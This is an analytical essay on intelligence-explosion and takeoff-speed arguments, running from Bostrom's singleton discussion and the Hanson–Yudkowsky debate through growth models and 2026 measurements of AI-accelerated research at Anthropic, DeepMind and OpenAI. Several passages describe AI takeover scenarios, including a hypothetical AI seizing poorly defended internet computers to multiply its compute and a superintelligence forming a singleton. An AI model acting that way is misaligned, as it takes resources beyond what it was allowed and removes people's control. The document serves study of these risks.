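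The example leaves out copying, which Bostrom discussed separately. Followers can imitate a leader, and governments can tax it, break it up or take it over. He thought these forces might weaken if the gap grew, since a follower too far behind may not understand what it is trying to copy. He also thought an AI would keep secrets better than a company does, because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

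Bostrom then asked whether the leader would use its advantage to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democratic world government, a dominant AI or even a set of self-enforcing global norms. The closest precedent he found counts against expecting the leader to form one. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who wanted it to keep that monopoly by threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the government instead offered to place nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused, and the monopoly ended without a singleton being formed by force or by agreement.

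Bostrom gave several reasons why people in such a position hold back. Conquest kills people and costs money, its results are uncertain, and most people and states would not stake everything on a chance of getting much more. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five.

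A superintelligent AI might have none of these restraints. It could want unlimited resources, foresee the results of its actions better, and act as a single agent with no faction to betray it. Human leaders with such an AI would keep some of their scruples, but using it would involve less risk and harm. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm every other country by pressing a button, without hurting anyone.

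A fast takeoff gives one project a decisive advantage only if rivals cannot copy its work in time and if intelligence turns into military or economic power about as quickly as it grows. That advantage leads to a singleton only if whoever holds it is willing to use it. If the AI itself holds the advantage, its willingness depends on its goals, which the speed of the takeoff does not affect.

### The debate of 2008

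Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the single-winner scenario six years before Bostrom's book. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand professionals. But the team had not become radically productive, even at making tools, and it then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones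 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak. People have invented writing, science and computers, but their brains have stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. He compared this self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, which makes the money grow exponentially rather than linearly. He thought such a loop would almost certainly either die out or explode, because a smooth and gentle takeoff requires returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

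He also described how a slow self-improvement loop could become a fast one. Suppose an AI needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a huge number, and multiplies its computing power by ten thousand. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and each later improvement runs on all the new machines.

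Hanson replied that real growth has dozens of causes that speed each other up, and that it is nearly always exponential. Anyone who picks two of those causes and ignores diminishing returns can produce an equation that goes to infinity. He also asked how much of a mind is "architecture", its few most important design choices, and how much is "content", the mass of smaller parts that a system accumulates. Twenty insights about architecture, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought an AI would need a factor of more than 10²⁰ to take over the world, since it would start out weaker than one person and have to outmatch billions. Yudkowsky thought that figure was too high for the critical stage. He expected that some years of work would bring an AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude, enough to develop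 nanotechnology.

Hanson listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows when success depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones more likely. It shrinks when information leaks, when rivals share technical standards and when firms buy parts from each other or own each other's shares. He thought farming and industry had spread widely mainly because information leaked. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input.

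Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster than it does now. He said their main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky did not insist on a takeoff within a week and wrote that two years would do. Hanson pointed out that if an AI on that timeline became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

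Hanson's case for diffusion does not address Yudkowsky's best point, which is that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not leave each other behind than to argue that AIs as a group will not leave humans behind. Hanson relied instead on property rights, arguing that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves and could not easily destroy people without threatening those institutions. Most of the argument about a single winner is therefore about who would hold power among the machines and their owners. People with no share in any of the projects might lose control whether or not one project wins.

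### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up Hanson's side of the argument in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, so Christiano's takeoff is "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

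Christiano's main argument was that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before they can build a good one. A somewhat worse AGI would already be so valuable that it would transform the economy before the better version arrived. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception.

Christiano thought the best counterargument was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a brain about four times the size, with mostly the same anatomy, let humans build a technological civilization. If the AI just short of human level resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the last improvement would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. Companies select each generation of AI for usefulness, so the last one before human level would be nothing like a chimpanzee.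 The models of 2026 support his view, since they are already very useful even though they fall short of people in important ways.

The two sides agree more than their labels suggest. A four-year transition and Yudkowsky's two-year version are both moderate takeoffs by Bostrom's definition. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in about three years. Clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. Progress in the model is continuous but steep, and the review compares it to the face of Mount Everest.

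Anyone can check whether a takeoff meets Christiano's definition, but world output may respond late to AI. Factories, laws and habits take years to change, while research inside a company can speed up much sooner. If AI automated its own development within two years, the economy might not have time for a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would count as fast even if the systems had improved smoothly. The rise in output that Christiano predicted has not appeared yet, and his version of events becomes less likely the closer human-level AI gets without it.

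### The race in late 2026

In November 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, led the field, and none was far ahead of the others. They had reached this position by spending very large sums on computing. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind.

These facts are strong evidence against a small team making one discovery and taking off from below human level. They barely affect Bostrom's position, because he had said only that he could not exclude a lone hacker. They are worse for Yudkowsky, who guessed in 2008, in what he called a rough eyeball estimate, that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as formidable as a human one. Nobody has found a design that efficient, and developers have instead improved their systems through steady work on a very large scale. Hanson was right that many groups would advance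 together and that followers would catch up through leaks and shared methods. He was less right about content, if content means a stock of facts and skills that people build up piece by piece. Systems acquired most of it from raw text using general learning methods, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is about being able to learn.

A race that is close now may not stay close. Bostrom's survey of earlier technologies would lead one to expect gaps of some months between competitors, and he argued that gaps of that size become decisive if a takeoff lasts weeks. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever a company keeps for its own use.

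The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose that two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every 18 months, the leader's system is about 12% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's system eight times as capable. In Bostrom's hyperbolic case, the ratio between the two systems' capabilities keeps growing. Seventeen months after the leader reaches the crossover, the ratio is about four, and within another month it is more than thirty.

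Automated AI research could therefore turn today's narrow lead into a wide one without any sudden discovery, but only if the research sped up a great deal and the follower could not copy the leader's results. Companies now sell access to their models, which lets rivals study them and gives those rivals a reason to hurry. A company that found its best model more valuable as a researcher than as a product might stop selling it, as in the business plan Hanson invented for UberTool.

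## The condition for runaway growth

Most models of an intelligence explosion rest on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI technology, t is time, k sets the starting pace, and the exponent r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down as A rises. Bostrom's examples fit this form, with constant recalcitrance giving r = 1 and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence giving r = 0.

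Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.5 a year:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1, growth is exponential and A doubles every 17 months. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. With r = 1.5, successive doublings take about 14, 10, 7 and 5 months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. The curves are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, the highest is only 14% above the lowest.

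### Where the exponent comes from

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord derives r from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort and is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is constant, as with a human workforce of fixed size, then r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth keeps slowing.

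Now suppose that AI does the research, and let A stand for its efficiency. Doubling A means that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With C for computing power, the labor supply is L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β), so r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore runs away if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 0.6 for a fixed human workforce and 1.2 for AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers.

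Ord calls the result a labor explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, a process nobody has a good model of.

Ord uses r for an exponent, but other researchers use it for the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ passes β, but above that point their values differ. In the example just given, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Someone who mistook the ratio for the exponent would expect each doubling to take 29% less time than the last, when the true figure is 13%. The ratio alone also doesn't determine speed, since λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04 give the same ratio of 1.5 but an exponent of only 1.02.

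### Solomonoff and Moravec

Computer scientists had this feedback loop in equations long before economists took an interest in it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and set it to 1 at the point where there are as many artificial researchers as there had been human ones. Computing power per dollar is x, and R is the rate of spending on new machines:

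dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

The constant makes x double every four years for as long as c stays at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole community, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. So cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred delays the infinity by less than a factor of five. (The four-year version that Chalmers credits to Solomonoff leaves out the money.)

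Solomonoff based a forecast on the middle case, in which $100 million would buy 10,000 machines of human ability and people spent $10 million a year. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. In his equations, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold and reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity, so the forecast depends on the equations holding until shortly before the point where they must fail.

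In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is an ordinary Moore's law, but if computers add it at a rate proportional to V, the result is a singularity. Moravec called the assumption about speed "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. When he weakened it, the singularity still occurred with V = W² and disappeared only with V = W, which gives an exponential.

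Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 is enough. Growth reaches infinity after one unit of time with an exponent of 2, after ten units with 1.1 and after a hundred with 1.01. In the same units, an ordinary exponential doubles every 0.69. He also found growth that falls just short of reaching infinity in a finite time, such as growth at a rate proportional to x(1 + log x), which gives the double exponential Kurzweil favored.

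In a 1999 mailing-list thread, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney, who had posted similar equations himself, was quick to question the assumption that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and more friction as the number of computers and people to coordinate increased. Someone replying in the thread complained that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. The later models include Finney's two objections, as β and λ, and still allow a singularity.

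### Whether computing power holds research back

The derivation of r assumes that AI research needs only researchers. Experiments also require computers, and a million artificial researchers may be of little use if they all have to wait for the same machines. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and research labor, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, firms use σ% more computing per researcher.

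When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes: extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, perhaps by designing better experiments and running fewer of them. Below 1, they are complements, and at zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with cars and drivers. In a model that gives the two inputs equal weight, having a hundred times as many researchers on the same computers would multiply effective research effort by about 30 if σ is 2, by 10 if σ is 1, and by less than 2 if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

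The condition for runaway growth changes accordingly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, hold the stock of computers fixed and find:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, as in the simple model |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (labor's weight in research) > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0: ideas get easier to find |

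The last condition is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. With raw computing power as the input, the estimate is σ = 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. But a company at the frontier may need experiments close in size to its largest models, and those models kept growing. They therefore repeated the estimate with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the new estimate was σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow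 a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company in every year spent a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the second estimate, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

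*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) answers the bottleneck objection by pointing out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers can run more and more of them. This answer depends on researchers being able to keep learning from experiments of a given size. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest model, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both by the same proportion, and the ratio between them does not change. Using small experiments to predict the results of large ones would help, but a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the condition for runaway growth, because AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

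### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask about the strength of the loop at a given moment. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or computing power. Better algorithms affect later progress directly, usually by making the next improvement harder, and also indirectly, by making AI more capable and so more useful in research. With some rearrangement, the condition becomes a product of three terms:

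(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

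Almost no data exist for the middle term. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The gain was close to nothing in early 2025, and the index had since risen by 16 points, so productivity grew by an average of about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, and engineers probably overstate the benefit. But Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so the latest points may have raised productivity by more than the earlier ones.

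Growth that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of its own training than others. The parts it cannot improve would become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described. Progress might also accelerate only in tasks that software can check, such as optimizing algorithms, with much less effect on the skills that matter to the wider economy. But more capable AI also earns money that companies can spend on computers, and this slower loop could sustain progress after the software loop weakens.

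Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that simple models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks that AI can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

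An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit growth. If only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more and more tasks, and the supply of artificial labor never grows. Tadepalli calculates a ratio of the λ/β type for each kind of progress, and both ratios have to exceed 1.

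| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The efficiency figure comes from the annual growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, and in the staff of leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans.

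Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of 200,000 simulations that produced one, with values drawn from ranges wide enough to cover the published evidence, and the evidence on efficiency varies by a factor of ten. The model also omits computing for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Counting that computing as an input would lower the ratio. If inputs had tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same efficiency figure would give a ratio of 0.84 instead of 1.07.

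The two 2026 results could both be right because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to keep its own progress accelerating. Tadepalli asks where growth would lead in the long run if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent rate. AI's contribution could be too small to sustain acceleration today and still be on course to produce explosive growth later.

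### What an infinite value means

Using these equations doesn't require believing that anything becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. A hyperbolic curve can be accurate for a while and then fail, just as an exponential fits the early part of Modis's S-curves. In the example at the start of this section, with r = 1.5, A passes 1,000 about six and a half weeks before the end of the fourth year. If growth followed the equation up to that point and then levelled off, A would never become infinite, but AI would already have improved a thousandfold.

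Sometimes progress looks infinite only because of the measure chosen. If an AI system's accuracy on a set of tasks rises to 100%, the average time between its failures on those tasks becomes infinite, but it may still be unable to do other tasks.

Ord doubts that growth would follow such a curve all the way, mainly because each trip around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. The equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that every small improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test a system before it can contribute. Suppose r = 2 and k = 1, with time measured in generations. In the continuous equation, A goes from 1 to infinity in a single generation. If the gains arrive only at the end of each generation, A grows extremely fast, from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it never becomes infinite.

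Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations keep getting shorter, quickly enough that infinitely many fit into that time. If they do, even adding the same amount in each generation is enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A new method of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

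He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth continues as a much faster exponential. It then levels off near some limit, which might come from silicon chips, neural networks or a lack of training data, and could be well below the greatest physically possible intelligence.

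This makes it hard to recognize an explosion while it is happening. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by the same amount each month, A would never become infinite, although the early figures could also fit a hyperbolic curve. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. They can still show that progress is dangerously fast. If automation made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

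Estimates of how far growth would go before it reached a limit are even rougher. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues report, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and ten years is a ten-billion-fold increase. The researchers estimated the limits of software partly by asking various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the brain. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author called those estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

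## What has been measured in AI laboratories

The models of runaway growth depend on an estimate of how much AI contributes to its own development. Until recently, almost all such estimates came from the companies that build AI. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let in a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models.

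### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They examined benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and surveys of employees, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

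The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers tasks with checkable answers. The figures below come from *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier pace |
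|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR's trend line since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, double the implied earlier pace of about 15. Cunningham and colleagues equate a doubling of algorithmic efficiency with about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. If Anthropic's scale is similar, 15 points a year corresponds to roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute, and 29 points to nearly ninetyfold.

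The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also considered that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, though it thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old one, AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast.

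The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), also quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon do so.

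Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that confidential details would not help other developers. The redacted material includes the reasons for the 80% figure. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff did not fully agree about it.

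Anthropic's safety policy sets a "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which is met when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In August the company wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company acknowledged that it might already exceed that factor, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

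### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, drew the most dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the point that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. The argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for doubt about the measurements, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
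2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, the increase in labor has to be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labor.
4. After several months at the new pace, the required speed-up of labor may be about 10 times.

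Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. The first step is consistent with the trends in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues report, which imply a figure of about 2.7 to 3.2. The second step is less well supported because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not establish. If the elasticity is 0.5 or less, extra labor alone could not make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

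Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the condition on *r* from the last section holds, which a single doubling of the pace does not establish. Cotra's third step suggests how the condition could fail, since AI's contribution might keep growing but only maintain the current pace.

### How fast the researchers are

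No one has directly measured a tenfold speed-up of labor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated speed-ups as high as 12 times for October 2026, and Cotra notes how well this fits. EconoTimes reports that METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

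In April, when Anthropic published a survey figure of 4 times for employee productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter reading. Under this reading, the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Its author thought a speed-up of that kind very unlikely. A person who finishes a piece of code four times as fast may honestly report a factor of 4 and still spend most of the week on other things.

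Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines a day by the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Improvement on narrow tasks has been greater. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring internal test of a single task, in which each new model tries to make training code run faster and the result can be checked by timing the code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

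A controlled trial would be better evidence than either, but trials have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025, and began a second study that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second study's results as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study probably left out the people whom AI helped most. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task took.

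### A jump, a new method or a loop

The index can be read in more than one way because it rests on a small number of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, a new and more capable line of models, with progress at the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

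A jump and a change of pace can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well if Mythos brought a jump and progress afterward was 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, AI may still be speeding up research, but the trend line overstates the effect because some of the progress came from introducing a new kind of model.

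Comparing companies raises a stronger challenge. Epoch AI dates an earlier speedup to April 2024, when the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster. Developers began training models to reason at length before answering around the same time. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that it was mainly OpenAI's models that sped up. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited the 2024 speedup to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

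This would help to explain METR's figure of 1.4. The industry-wide baseline already includes OpenAI's faster progress after 2024, so Anthropic's later acceleration adds less to it. It also shows that a change of method can double the pace for a long time without a feedback loop. METR may have an answer to this, since it saw data on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, but if so, the answer was redacted. According to Mowshowitz, METR had expected much less, which makes it less likely that its staff's expectations biased the result.

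### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and did not find it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found in October that AI wrote most of its production code, while its internal index of capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and more investment in the organization.

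The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) seems to contradict this. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the company's report and the interview, or an executive promoting new models may have spoken less carefully than the company wrote in its report. Both statements could also be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do a large and growing share of the research while progress continued at the old rate. Removing the AI would then slow progress, even though the laboratory's index had never sped up.

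The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. DeepMind and Anthropic both report that AI writes most of their code, but only one of them has measured a clear acceleration.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results, one on each side of February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing power, which would suggest a slowdown.

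This is the largest break in any of the laboratory data, but it is not a sevenfold acceleration in the models' capabilities. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and explained that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write working programs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long output. Solving a benchmark problem may take thousands of words of reasoning, while loss measures how well a model predicts each next piece of text.

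The break may also have ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that solving the problem around March 2026 let it apply two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described that month's model as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that anyone who proposes a more exciting explanation should first rule it out. A backlog eventually runs out, so if the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, this explanation will be much less plausible.

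### Which experiments to run

The strongest reason to doubt that artificial researchers could cause an intelligence explosion was that they would all have to wait for the same computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research judgment, which could ease this shortage. For each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments, so that the test separates research judgment from programming skill.

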